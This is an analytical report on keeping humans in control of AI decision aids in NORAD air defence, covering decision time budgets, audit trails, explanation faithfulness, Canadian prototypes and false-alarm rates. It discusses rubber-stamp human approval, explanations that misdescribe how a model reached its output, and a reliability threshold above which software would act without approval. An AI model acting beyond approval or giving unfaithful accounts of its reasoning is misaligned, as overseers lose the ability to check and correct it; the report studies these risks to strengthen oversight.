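Whether five minutes is enough depends on what the operator has to do. Suppose that reading the track and the software's suggested label takes 20 seconds, searching the flight plans 30, trying the radio 60, and calling civilian air traffic control 90. The check then takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, which leaves 1 minute 40 seconds to spare, and its result could change the decision. But if two silent aircraft appear together and one operator handles both, the second check ends 1 minute 40 seconds late. A requirement should therefore state how many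 simultaneous tracks it covers and in what share of trials the crew must finish in time, since an average time would not show how often crews finish late.

NORAD's fighters cannot hit the fast object, so human approval of a launch would serve no purpose. The last column therefore assumes a defence that can hit it. Even then, 45 seconds is too short for the full check, though it may be enough for a narrower one. No airliner flies at 6,000 km/h, so the operator has little need to call air traffic control. The remaining question is whether the object exists, as it was in the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. In November 1979 some officers noticed anomalies within a minute, although the formal conference took several more. An operator might be able to answer the question in 45 seconds if raw data from an independent sensor is displayed beside the track, but probably not if getting that data means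 telephoning another headquarters.

Faster software and detecting the object further away both gain time. With the assumptions in the last column, extending radar coverage from 300 km to about 560 km would leave time for the full check of 3 minutes 20 seconds. Every extra 100 km adds a minute against the fast object and nearly seven against the silent aircraft. How quickly a decision must be made therefore depends partly on where the sensors are. Hypersonic missiles would leave even less time, since FedScoop gives their speed as 15 times the speed of sound, at which they would cover 300 km in about one minute.

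### How far back the human should stand

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2020, a senator asked General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then NORAD's commander, whether requiring human involvement puts the United States at a disadvantage against adversaries who do not require it. O'Shaughnessy argued for speed, saying that the military had to move away from having a human in the loop, and from systems in which "the human is the loop", and put the human on the loop instead. Machines would do what they can and should do, while people would keep the key decisions that they must make on ethical and moral grounds. He also conceded that NORAD lacked adequate sensors to detect an approach over the Arctic, which left him short of the warning time needed for a human check.

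He did not list the decisions he would hand over. FedScoop took him to mean that AI would act without prior approval, but his words could also describe software that tracks and alerts by itself while people decide whether to fire. That second reading is hard to disagree with, because a person who copies a track from one screen to another adds delay and very little judgement. In the table, automatic links cut communication from two minutes to ten seconds without taking any important decision away from people.

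Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force drew a more cautious lesson from a non-NORAD experiment in 2025 on matching weapons to targets. He says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options were not viable. For example, it might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to judge whether the options were viable.

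Both of his observations matter for the time budget. Sixteen minutes of planning would be too long in either case, while eight seconds leaves plenty of time in the case of the silent aircraft. But if the commander then has five minutes to review ten options, each option gets 30 seconds. If the commander has only 45 seconds, each gets 4.5 seconds. Claude's safeguard therefore needs a short list of options, from which ordinary software has already removed those ruled out by weather or range.

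The two generals' views conflict only where they concern the same decision. Couch and Miller state that AI cannot speed up a decision while a person remains in the loop for that decision. They propose that people supervise the lower-level decisions and make the higher-level ones. This works for the silent aircraft, where software can merge the radar data and the commander can still approve the launch. It stops working when the higher-level decision must be made faster than a person can make it.

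In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that people command the machine instead of controlling it. They think insisting on direct control amounts to micromanagement and gives up much of the military advantage of autonomy. A commander would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk in advance, as Western armies claim to do with human subordinates. Boardman and McNeish also accept control in advance where events move too fast for real-time control, with limits on place, time and permitted actions, and criteria for aborting. They add that somebody then has to foresee the legal and moral contingencies. Patriot's largely automatic procedure in Iraq shows what can happen when conditions differ from those foreseen.

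A human subordinate may notice that the orders no longer fit the situation. Commanders can also check beforehand what a subordinate has understood. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe briefings in which subordinates restate the mission and explain their plans, so the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts. A rough equivalent for software would be to run it on simulated tracks before a shift and show the commander what it would have done. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined operation and give no evidence that crews could command software this way.

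Several authors think human approval is a weak safeguard even when there is time for it. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from a British AI security research body, argues that human overseers cannot catch what they cannot see. It is an opinion piece without experiments, but the balloon that NORAD's radars filtered out is a real example. Madison and colleagues report a widely held principle that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as acceptable human control. Richard and colleagues describe how approval can become a rubber stamp. The software's output sets the number of items each officer must review, so officers have the least time for each item when operations are busiest. Officers also approve more often as the system becomes more reliable and as approving becomes a habit.

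None of these papers proposes removing the human operator. LASR would keep human approval as one safeguard among several, alongside stress tests and more robust software. Richard and colleagues would record every rejection with its reasons. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect crew working with software that is right 98% of the time would approve 98% of its advice. Testers need trials with deliberately wrong advice to find out how the crew handles the other 2%.

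### Two decision loops and their crossing points

Dividing authority settles who decides, but the operator and machine must still exchange information, and that exchange can fail. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method for finding such failures at the design stage, when they are cheaper to fix. The method starts from OODA, a model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. In an OODA² diagram, taken from earlier work on military aviation by LaMonica and colleagues, the person and the machine each have a cycle, and arrows show where one passes something to the other. Each arrow ends at an "observe" step because the receiver must first take in whatever is sent.

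For the silent aircraft, the software observes radar returns, orients by comparing the track with flight plans, decides on a suggested label and acts by displaying it. The operator observes the label along with other evidence, such as radio silence, works out what it means, decides on an identification and enters it. The software begins its next cycle by observing that entry.

The two cycles can run at very different speeds. If the software updates every 10 seconds and the operator's check takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, the software completes 20 cycles during one of the operator's. By the time the operator accepts a label, the screen may show a different one. A diagram with a single shared loop would not show this problem.

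### The five-step failure analysis

Larwood and colleagues, at the British engineering firm Synoptix, describe a method with five steps. First, the analyst draws the activities of person and machine in separate lanes. Second, the analyst marks every point where something crosses between lanes, and third, applies a general list of possible failures to each crossing. Fourth, the analyst makes these failures specific to the system being studied. Fifth, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The paper concentrates on the middle three steps.

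The general list includes six questions about the machine. Accuracy is the probability that it gives an acceptable response to inputs drawn from a stated range of conditions. Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking this figure down by type of case, because a good average can hide a bad result for one type. Separating precision from recall also helps. If the software labels 100 tracks as airliners and 95 of them are, its precision is 95%. If 190 airliners were present, its recall is only 50%, because it found half of them. Bias is a persistent pattern in the unacceptable responses, as when most of the missed objects are slow.

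Variability is how much the response changes when the machine receives the same input again. Language models vary by design, and software that remembers earlier inputs may vary as well. Stability is how much the response changes when the input changes slightly. If software shows a warning whenever a threat score exceeds 50%, a score that wavers between 49% and 51% makes the warning flicker. Engineers can add hysteresis, which means switching the warning on at one threshold and off at a lower one, perhaps 55% and 45%. When a score rises slowly, the warning then appears later, which leaves less of the time budget.

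Uncertainty covers whether the machine gives less weight to doubtful inputs and reports its confidence in its output. Robustness covers whether performance declines gradually or collapses near the edge of the operating domain. For the silent aircraft, that edge might be the outer limit of radar coverage, where echoes are weak and infrequent.

The analyst also considers whether the operator uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. One fault in the machine can lead to opposite human failures. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional airport where AI recommends a new landing order after an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If controllers cannot understand the recommendation in time, some may learn to ignore the software and others may follow it blindly. The paper identifies two possible causes of the fault, data at the edge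 of the operating domain and an output that changes after tiny changes in input.

The paper's example of command and control is runway scheduling, where traffic mostly cooperates with the controller. In air defence, an adversary may study the software and shape what it observes. The paper leaves security questions to later work, so an air defence analyst would also have to account for deception.

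### The method applied to the silent aircraft

The table applies the method to six exchanges. The failures are hypothetical, and none is a known fault in CBC2.

| Exchange | Failure | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shows the track | Stability: the track jumps to a neighbouring aircraft | The crew checks the wrong aircraft | Flag doubtful matches and show a second radar's data |
| Software suggests "scheduled airliner" | Uncertainty: the label rests on a poor flight-plan match but looks certain | The operator accepts it, or loses minutes disproving it | Show the matched plan and how far the track departs from it |
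| Software recommends which fighters to send | Stability: the recommendation keeps changing | The commander starts the review again | Add hysteresis, and hold the option still during review unless a major fact changes |
| Operator enters "unknown" | Variability: the next update sometimes overwrites the entry | Crew and software work from different identifications | Keep the entry until an operator changes it |
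| Commander approves a launch | The approval reaches the software after the track has turned | Fighters head for the wrong place | Tie each approval to one version of the plan and let it expire |
| Commander reviews many recommendations | Misuse: the commander approves them unread | The software in effect decides | Limit the number per person and record rejections |

A small technical fault can use up the time for a human decision. Suppose the aircraft is near the edge of radar coverage, so its estimated speed wavers and the software keeps switching its recommendation between two fighter bases. The commander's check takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, plus 40 seconds to take in each new recommendation. Three changes extend it to 5 minutes 20 seconds, which is 20 seconds over the time limit. The commander then either launches late or approves the recommendation without reading it. An accuracy test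 could miss the fault because both bases might be acceptable.

The remedies can cause new failures. Freezing a recommendation helps the commander read it, but it also hides new information, so somebody has to define which facts are important enough to interrupt. A system that keeps operators' entries also keeps any mistakes in them. The analyst should add each remedy to the diagram and trace it again.

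The method cannot estimate how likely any of these failures is. A failure in the table might happen every night or once in ten years, and only records and trials can show which. The method therefore cannot show that a system is safe enough, but testers can use it to decide what to measure.

The method cannot prove that its list of possible failures is complete. Larwood and colleagues say that their questions are not exhaustive and that the method does not replace established safety engineering or human factors work. They prescribe no fixed procedure for tracing effects, so two analysts may reach different results. They also do not test whether the method finds more faults than others do. Combinations are a further problem because accidents often involve more than one fault, and the 36 possible failures given by six exchanges and six machine questions form 630 pairs.

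The analyst also examines only the exchanges that someone has drawn in the diagram. On the Vincennes, the mistaken report of a descent passed from one sailor to others. A diagram with one lane for "the human" would not show that exchange, so an air defence crew needs a lane for each role. Even a careful diagram may not be enough for agentic AI, because an analyst cannot list the agents' exchanges in advance. Richard and colleagues point out that such agents generate their exchanges with one another as they run, and may call on tools or other agents that were not there during testing.

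## Canadian prototypes for recording, explaining and learning from decisions

If nobody can list every exchange between operator and machine in advance, a headquarters needs good records of those that took place. Canada's defence department asked for something close to this in a funding competition for tools that would give NORAD "trusted and verifiable AI decisions". Three Canadian prototypes deal with parts of the problem. Verifiable Human Autonomy Teaming (VHAT) would let people audit the machine's advice, a simulator from the company Calian measured how operators reacted to a machine, and Cognitive Shadow, from the defence company Thales, learns to imitate expert operators. No published account connects any of them to CBC2.

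### What the department asked for

The Department of National Defence's *Best of both worlds* offers up to $200,000 for up to six months of work, and up to $1 million more for a further year if the result looks promising. Like Morrison and colleagues, the department worries that the volume of data can exceed what even experienced operators can handle in time. It expects AI to be critical but warns that many AI systems work in conditions nobody can specify beforehand, that some of the data will come from new or partly unreliable sources, and that nobody can fully trust the integrity of the AI's processes and outputs.

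These warnings imply a limit on what testing can show before a system enters service. Tests cover an operating domain, and if nobody can describe that domain fully, some of the evidence has to come from records of the system in use.

Entries had to focus on advanced training, after-action analysis, or both. The department does not explain why, but both settings have practical advantages. Bad advice in a simulator endangers nobody, and the instructor knows what each simulated aircraft is and can immediately check the software's label. By the time of an after-action review, a fighter pilot may have seen the aircraft, so the label can be checked against what the pilot saw.

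After-action reviews can miss threats that the software labelled routine. Suppose that in one month the software labels 990 tracks routine and 10 suspicious, and fighters inspect the 10. The reviewers learn how many of the 10 alarms were false, but nothing about the other 990 tracks. If one of those was a bomber that turned back before the coast, its label still looks correct in the log. Reviewers could check a random sample of the routine tracks against evidence that the software never had, such as airport landing records.

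The challenge is vaguer about what "verifiable" means. The essential outcomes include verifiable decisions, but the phrase "test, evaluation, and audit" appears only under desired outcomes, where it applies to AI-enabled decisions about continental surveillance. The department does not list the data to keep, set a standard for replaying a decision or limit errors. It also treats trust and verifiability almost as one goal, although they can diverge. Trust is an attitude of the operator. A friendly interface might raise it without improving the software, and an audit that uncovers errors should lower it.

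### VHAT: a design for auditable advice

Moslem Ouled Sghaier, Melita Hadzagic and Elisa Shahbazian presented VHAT at a conference in Montreal in May 2024, and IEEE (2024) published their paper, *Verifiable Human Autonomy Teaming for NORAD C2 Operations*, in the proceedings. VHAT's aims closely match the department's challenge. According to the abstract, it would automate identification, tracking and trajectory prediction, using machine-learning models tailored to air defence. Operators would use it through a graphical interface, and it would support training and the auditing of the AI's advice. The abstract mentions distributed data processing, which suggests inputs from several places, but does not name the sensors.

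One motive for the work is the hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It makes trajectory prediction much harder. The most basic predictor assumes that an object will keep its present speed and direction. Over four minutes, the silent aircraft at 15 km a minute would travel 60 km, and a 10-degree turn at the start would put it about 10 km from the predicted point. An object flying at 100 km a minute would travel 400 km, and the same turn would put it about 70 km away. A useful display therefore has to show a quickly growing region where the object may be.

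Predictions are also the easiest kind of AI output to audit. If the system stores each one, engineers can compare it with the object's radar position four minutes later and count how often the object was inside the predicted region. Identifications cannot be checked automatically in this way, because the system can track an aircraft for hours without receiving any evidence of whether "scheduled airliner" was the right label.

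The abstract calls VHAT's architecture "conceptual". It also describes an interface, so part of the system may have been working software, but it reports no operator trials, error rates or audits. VHAT is therefore evidence that engineers have considered how to build auditing into an air defence aid, but it is too early to say that the result works.

### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is a stored record of inputs, software version, machine advice and human decisions that people can use to reconstruct a decision. The table shows what an audit trail would require for the silent aircraft. The times and events are invented but fit the time budget given earlier.

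| Time | Event | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Radar detects the aircraft | The radar data, including echoes that the filter discarded, with the time of each measurement and of its arrival |
| 14:01:00 | Software forms a track and suggests "scheduled airliner" | Software and model versions, settings, flight plans as they stood at that moment, the confidence score and the next most likely label |
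| 14:01:05 | Operator opens the track | Exactly what the screen showed |
| 14:04:20 | Operator rejects the label and enters "unknown" | Radio and telephone recordings, the flight plans the operator opened, and a brief reason entered at the time |
| 14:04:50 | Commander approves a launch | The commander's identity, the version of the plan, and the rule that gave the authority |
| 14:18:50 | Fighter pilot sees an airliner with a dead radio | The pilot's report, stored as a new entry that changes none of the earlier ones |

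Suppose the record shows that the software had matched the track to a flight plan for an aircraft that had already landed. Its label was then right by luck, and the operator had good reason to reject it. Reviewers who kept only the label and the pilot's report would see that the software was right and the operator was wrong. They would learn the wrong lesson and might tell the operator to trust the software more.

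Engineers can check whether the machine's half of the record is complete by running the stored version of the software on the stored inputs. If it no longer suggests "scheduled airliner", something is missing, often the tracker's earlier estimate. Tracking software updates that estimate with each new echo, so a replay that starts at 14:01:00 needs the estimate from just before then. Even with a complete record, the results can differ slightly because some computers add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. This rarely matters unless a score is almost exactly on a threshold.

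Nobody can rerun an operator's decision to find the reasons for it, and an operator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will remember the doubts differently. The table therefore includes a reason recorded at the time. Choosing "flight plan does not fit" from a short menu might take five seconds. There is time for that in the five minutes available for the silent aircraft, but it is a ninth of the 45 seconds available for the fast object, so in that case the operator should probably give the reason after the decision. Supervisors must also not treat the entries as grounds for blame, or operators will learn to choose the reasons that keep them out of trouble.

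Reviewers need assurance that nobody has altered the record. A common technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later code, so a separate organisation should hold copies of the latest one. Even then, the chain shows only that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it. In June 1980, NORAD's faulty chip corrupted messages before transmission, and a chain that started after the chip would have preserved the false numbers.

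Storage need not be a major obstacle. If each of 750 radar feeds produced one megabit per second (an assumed figure), a year of recordings would take up about 3 petabytes, or roughly 150 large hard drives. Storing the unfiltered echoes as well could take many times more space. Deleting those echoes after a few weeks unless something happened would save space. But when a filter hides an object, as it hid the balloon, nothing appears to have happened, so the system would delete the data that a later investigation would need most.

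### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

A complete record lets engineers reproduce the software's advice, but it does not show an operator why the software gave it. Thales' *Securing the backbone* (2025) says that AI for critical missions must be explainable, which it defines as clearly communicating how a recommendation was derived. Under this definition, an explanation must be both clear and accurate, because a clear explanation can still misdescribe how the software produced its output.

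A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose a program labels a track "airliner" when it scores at least 60 points. It gives 50 points for an airliner's usual speed, 40 for a usual altitude and 10 for a matching flight plan. The silent aircraft scores 100, and the screen displays "airliner: matches flight plan". The flight plan does match, and operators would find this explanation convincing. But without the flight plan the aircraft would still score 90 and keep the label, so an operator who spends 30 seconds confirming the plan has checked something that did not affect the result. The speed did affect it, because without those points the aircraft would score only 50 and lose the label.

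Anyone can read the points in the toy program. A large learned model may combine millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason, so developers often add a separate procedure to explain its output afterwards. If they judge that procedure by whether users find its explanations clear, they may end up with one whose explanations are convincing but not necessarily accurate. A language model that writes out its reasons has a similar weakness, because those reasons are also output and may not describe the calculation behind the label.

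Engineers can test an explanation by changing the input it cites. If the screen cites the flight plan, they delete the plan from the stored inputs and run the software again to see whether the label changes. If the flight plan and the transponder code are each enough to produce that label, deleting either one alone leaves the label unchanged and both look irrelevant, so the engineers also have to delete them together. Deleting an input can also create a case unlike any in the training data, and the model's response may then be a poor guide to how it handles normal traffic.

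Another approach is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The path through the tree shows how the model actually reached its answer. But a rule can be easy to read and still be wrong, like the filter that hid the balloon.

### Calian's simulator and its two operators

Calian worked on the operator's side of the challenge. According to its *Innovation project* (2024), the company aimed to test whether human-autonomy teaming is viable for a NORAD headquarters with a high volume of data, and to measure operators' trust in an AI assistant. It adapted T4-ATC, its simulator for training military air traffic controllers without an instructor or role-players, and simulated two Royal Canadian Air Force airfields, each with several runways. Two operators with NORAD experience made timed decisions using radar and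 visual displays, radio communication and machine-generated speech.

The operators also wore caps with sensors that measured voltages from the brain. AI software interpreted these as emotions, traits and cognitive states, which Calian recorded alongside the operators' decisions. In principle, this could make an audit trail more useful. A log might show that an operator approved a recommendation after four seconds, but not whether the operator was confident, confused or overloaded.

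Calian calls the operators' trust the project's greatest challenge. The participants showed some frustration with their automated counterparts, and the company says it does not yet know whether other operators would react the same way. It suggests that very experienced people have great confidence in their existing procedures and may have to move away from them. The small sample also made the brain data harder to interpret than expected, and Calian is most confident in its conclusion that it can collect such data.

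Two people are too few to show how common a reaction is. Calian does not say how many of them were frustrated. If both were, and they had been a random sample of NORAD operators, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all operators who would be frustrated would run from 16% to 100%. Calian proposes a follow-up with 12 operators. If all 12 were frustrated, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 100%, but if 6 were, it would run from 21% to 79%.

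Calian's account mentions no comparison runs without the assistant, so the AI's advice, the artificial voice, the unfamiliar task or the cap could have caused the frustration. Adding participants would not settle the cause. The cap's readings also depend on AI, and somebody has to check that what it labels "frustration" matches what operators report feeling. The task also limits what the trial shows about air defence, because airfield traffic, as in the runway-scheduling example, mostly cooperates.

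Calian concludes that any technology will underperform if its operators do not trust the information it gives them. This is true when the information is correct, but when it is wrong, distrust protects the team. The published account does not include how often the assistant was right when the operators became frustrated. Without those data, existing methods for measuring trust and reliance cannot show whether an operator's distrust was justified.

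### How Cognitive Shadow learns from experts

Cognitive Shadow is meant to copy the knowledge of experienced operators. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a toolkit for policy capturing, which means using people's decisions to infer a rule that would reproduce them. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Thales.

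Experts first label cases. Each case lists features, such as speed, altitude and whether the transponder replies, together with the expert's decision. Machine-learning algorithms then search for a model that predicts the decision from the features. For the silent aircraft, the model might predict that this expert would enter "unknown".

During live work, the tool can recommend a label before the operator decides, or wait until the operator has decided and raise a flag if the decision differs from the prediction. Waiting keeps the operator's first judgement independent of the machine, which makes a disagreement more informative, but the flag then comes when the operator has the least time left. The tool keeps adjusting its models as operators respond.

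A model of an expert's judgement can help that same expert because people apply their own rules inconsistently, especially when tired or overloaded, while the model applies them the same way every time. *Shootout-89* (2013), a comparison of systems that forecast severe weather, describes it as well established that simple formulas that add up weighted variables can often outperform the experts whose judgement they capture. This holds when uncertainty is high, the variables overlap in what they measure, and more of any given variable always makes the event more likely or always makes it less likely.

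Air defence meets the last condition only in part. Speed is a counterexample, since a very fast object may be a missile and a very slow one a surveillance balloon, while most objects at speeds in between are ordinary traffic. A weighted sum cannot represent this pattern, but a decision tree can. Unlike severe-weather forecasters, air defence operators may also face an adversary who tries to deceive them.

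The newest part of Cognitive Shadow is a second model that uses the features of the situation to predict whether the first model's answer will be correct. It gives a reliability score between 0 and 1. If the first model had been right on 95% of fast aircraft but only 60% of slow ones, the second could learn to give scores of about 0.95 and 0.60. The developers call this "metacognition", although it is based on statistics about past errors, not introspection. The second model needs errors to learn from. If the first model is right 95% of the time, it makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, which may be too few to reveal a pattern among rare kinds of aircraft.

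Schulze and colleagues point out that designers could set a threshold on this score, above which the software decides by itself. The software would then act without approval instead of only advising, and safety would depend on what the score means.

### The NORAD study and the maritime experiment

Thales researchers have extended this work to NORAD. *AI Agents Learning Human Decision Policies for Collaborative Situation Assessment in NORAD C2 Operations*, by Tanya Paul, Daniel Lafond and three others, appears in the contents list of a May 2024 conference in Toronto (IEEE, 2024). The title shows that they applied policy capturing to NORAD's task of working out what is happening in the air. The list contains no results, so the more informative evidence comes from the surveillance of ships in the Canadian Arctic.

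Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026) describes that research, which involves Dalhousie, Université Laval, Thales and the defence department's research agency. The researchers use simulations that ordinary people can learn, because military experts are hard to get hold of and may not be free to discuss their work. This approach is sensible for studying how people use a machine, but the shortage of experts seriously constrains a method that depends on them to label cases. Seven yes-or-no features give 128 combinations, which one expert could label in about 43 minutes at 20 seconds each. With 20 features there are more than a million, so the model has to generalise from a small sample that probably contains few of the most unusual cases.

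Schulze and colleagues report the first phase of the experiment, in which participants had no AI aid. They analysed 35 people, nearly 90% of them students, after excluding four low-scoring outliers. In each 12-minute scenario, participants classified 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting suspicious features, such as a tracking transmitter that was off. Vessels with up to two suspicious features were friendly, those with three or four were uncertain, and those with five to seven were suspect. The features changed twice during each scenario, so participants had to keep rechecking vessels they had already classified.

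Participants classified about 81% of vessels correctly, and their mistakes usually made a vessel look less threatening than it was. In a scenario about an enemy blockade, they recognised only 60% of the suspect vessels, compared with 71% and 75% in the other two main scenarios. However, 96% of the vessels they called suspect in the blockade scenario were suspect. Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy that avoids accusing harmless ships. Alternatively, participants may not have rechecked vessels that had changed. If more vessels became suspicious than became harmless, outdated labels alone would produce the same pattern. The researchers also recorded how quickly participants noticed such changes, which should help to separate the two explanations.

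In the next phase, Cognitive Shadow will recommend a label for each vessel, and in the phase after that it will also show its confidence. The maritime work has so far shown how unaided people err at this task, but not yet that the tool helps them do it better.

### Agreement with experts and correctness

One purpose of the first phase was to collect data for training Cognitive Shadow. A model that learned from these participants could miss suspect vessels too, and would still score highly for agreeing with them. This is the main objection to the approach, and how serious it is depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

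A model that learns the most common answer filters out people's random slips but keeps their shared misconceptions. For example, people might recognise 60 of 100 suspect vessels on average. If each vessel is recognised by 60% of people, the model labels all 100 correctly, which is much better than a typical participant. If everyone recognises the same 60 vessels, the model misses the other 40, just as people do.

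Agreement is still useful evidence if somebody knows how accurate the experts are. When a model and an expert agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracy can differ only in the cases where they disagree. If they agree 95% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time, the model must be right between 85% and 95% of the time. But if experts are right on only 60% of slow objects, 95% agreement on slow objects means the model is right on 55% to 65% of them.

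The reliability score has the same weakness. If developers count the first model as correct whenever it matches the expert, a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of agreeing with the expert. For slow objects, the score could be high enough to let the software act alone even though its answers were wrong more than a third of the time. To estimate the chance that the first model is right, the second model must be trained on cases whose true answer is known from a source other than the expert, such as a scripted exercise or a pilot's report.

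The objection also affects the tool's value as a check on the operator, because a model that reproduces an operator's habitual mistakes cannot catch them. Suppose the operator and the model each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no judgements wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the tool flags about 90 of the operator's mistakes and raises about 90 false alarms. If the model has copied the operator's errors exactly, the two never disagree and the tool flags nothing.

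Supporters can reply that many dangerous mistakes are not habitual. On the Vincennes, the crew came to believe that a climbing airliner was descending, although the ship's altitude data were correct. A model of how the same officers classify aircraft on a calm day, reading the altitude directly, might have flagged the error. Admiral Crowe thought the altitude error was probably not decisive, so the warning might not have saved the airliner. Still, a model of the operator's own judgement is best suited to catching this kind of slip. In many live cases there is also no better standard than expert opinion, because nobody will know the true answer until a pilot looks.

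A tool that learns continuously may also learn from its own output, if an operator accepts its label without checking and the tool treats that acceptance as a new expert decision. Agreement between operator and tool will then rise even if accuracy falls. The audit trail can prevent this by recording whether the operator decided before or after seeing the advice, so that developers can train the model only on independent decisions. It also has to identify the exact version of the model behind each recommendation, which may mean storing a new version every few minutes if the tool adjusts itself during a shift.

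## Measuring a machine's errors when real attacks are rare

Testers can score software only on cases where someone knows the true answer. Almost all of these cases are harmless traffic, such as the thousands of airliners that land at their planned destinations every day, because attacks on North America are very rare. A tester can therefore find out within weeks how often a threat detector raises false alarms, but might wait decades to find out how often it misses an attack.

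### Alarms when threats are rare

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real threats for which the software raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless tracks for which it raises one. An operator looking at an alarm also needs to know the software's precision, which is the share of alarms caused by real threats. Precision depends on how common threats are as well as on the other two rates.

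In an invented example, a sector handles 10,000 tracks a day, and one track in 100,000 is a threat. The software detects 99% of threats and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Over ten days it processes 99,999 harmless tracks and one threat, and it raises about 1,000 false alarms and, very probably, one real one. The operators get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In general,

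share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of tracks that are threats, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The table shows how the result changes when one of the software's rates improves.

| Software | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
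| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |

Detecting a higher share of threats hardly helps here, because there is only one threat to detect. The false alarm rate has to fall to about the threat rate before half of the alarms are real. At 3 minutes 20 seconds per check, 100 false alarms a day would take up more than five and a half hours of operators' time. How operators respond to so many false alarms needs a separate test.

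A single accuracy figure is nearly useless in these conditions. Software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of tracks correctly, while the software in the example classifies only 99% correctly. A test with equal numbers of threats and harmless tracks overstates the share of alarms that are real. With 1,000 of each, the same software would raise 990 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real, compared with 0.1% in daily traffic. A test report should give the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of alarms that would be real in the traffic the sector expects.

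A second source of evidence, such as another sensor, can remove most false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the first's. Suppose the second sensor checks every alarm and has the same two rates as the first. False alarms drop from 100 a day to one, and about one in 11 of the remaining alarms is real. The detection rate falls slightly, to 98%, because both sensors now have to detect the threat. But if both sensors can mistake a flock of birds for a threat, the second one removes far fewer false alarms than in this example.

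### The 2023 balloon and the cost of a filter

These rates cover only objects that become tracks. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), a US think tank, the surveillance radars that feed NORAD's sectors can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots (roughly 46 to 5,600 km/h). Operators can also set a minimum speed, known as a velocity gate, to keep cars, birds and weather off their screens. Raising the gate removes more of this clutter but also hides more slow objects.

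Officials described only in general terms how NORAD changed its radar settings after the Chinese surveillance balloon of early 2023. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said at a briefing on 12 February that NORAD had adjusted some velocity gates to see smaller objects better, and that radars can also filter by altitude (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). The next day, spokesman John Kirby said that the changes covered the radars' filters and their gains, meaning how strongly they amplify weak echoes (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

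Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, gave the clearest account to Canadian members of parliament, recorded in the Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence* (2023). He said NORAD had set up its sensors to find long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles. After detecting the balloon, it reanalysed its radar data and lowered the filter to pick up objects that were slower or had a smaller radar cross-section (how large an object looks to radar). He accepted that this risked more false contacts from birds or windblown dust. None of these officials gave the old settings, the new ones or the number of extra contacts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more false contacts the change produced.

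Their statements also do not show that a filter hid this particular balloon, though Morrison and colleagues' account implies that one did. VanHerck testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023) that he learned of the balloon on 27 January and that his radars detected it the next day near St. Matthew Island, Alaska. General Wayne Eyre, then head of Canada's armed forces, said in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #52 for National Defence* that the balloon was easier to spot because it was so big, and that operators changed their search only afterwards. Pelletier did mention radar gaps along part of the balloon's route.

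Earlier balloons are better evidence of missed objects. Erickson (2023), in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, counts four that approached or crossed the United States without anyone detecting them in real time. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted VanHerck as saying "we did not detect those threats". Filters are a plausible reason, but so are gaps in radar coverage.

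Pelletier thought the lower filter had probably made it possible to detect the three smaller objects that US fighters shot down that month. A member of the Canadian committee quoted President Biden's later assessment that the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. If so, the radars had correctly detected unidentified objects, but anyone counting threats would score all three as false alarms. Testers have to decide before they start whether they are counting unidentified objects or threats.

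Even deciding whether an object was there can be difficult. On Saturday 11 February, NORAD sent fighters to investigate a radar contact over Montana, but the pilots did not identify any object to match the "radar hits", according to a NORAD statement in The Washington Times (2023). Several hours later, operators began to see an intermittent contact further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, though this had not been confirmed. A fighter shot it down over Lake Huron on Sunday. Someone scoring the Montana contact on Saturday night would have recorded a false alarm, and would probably have changed it to a detection on Sunday.

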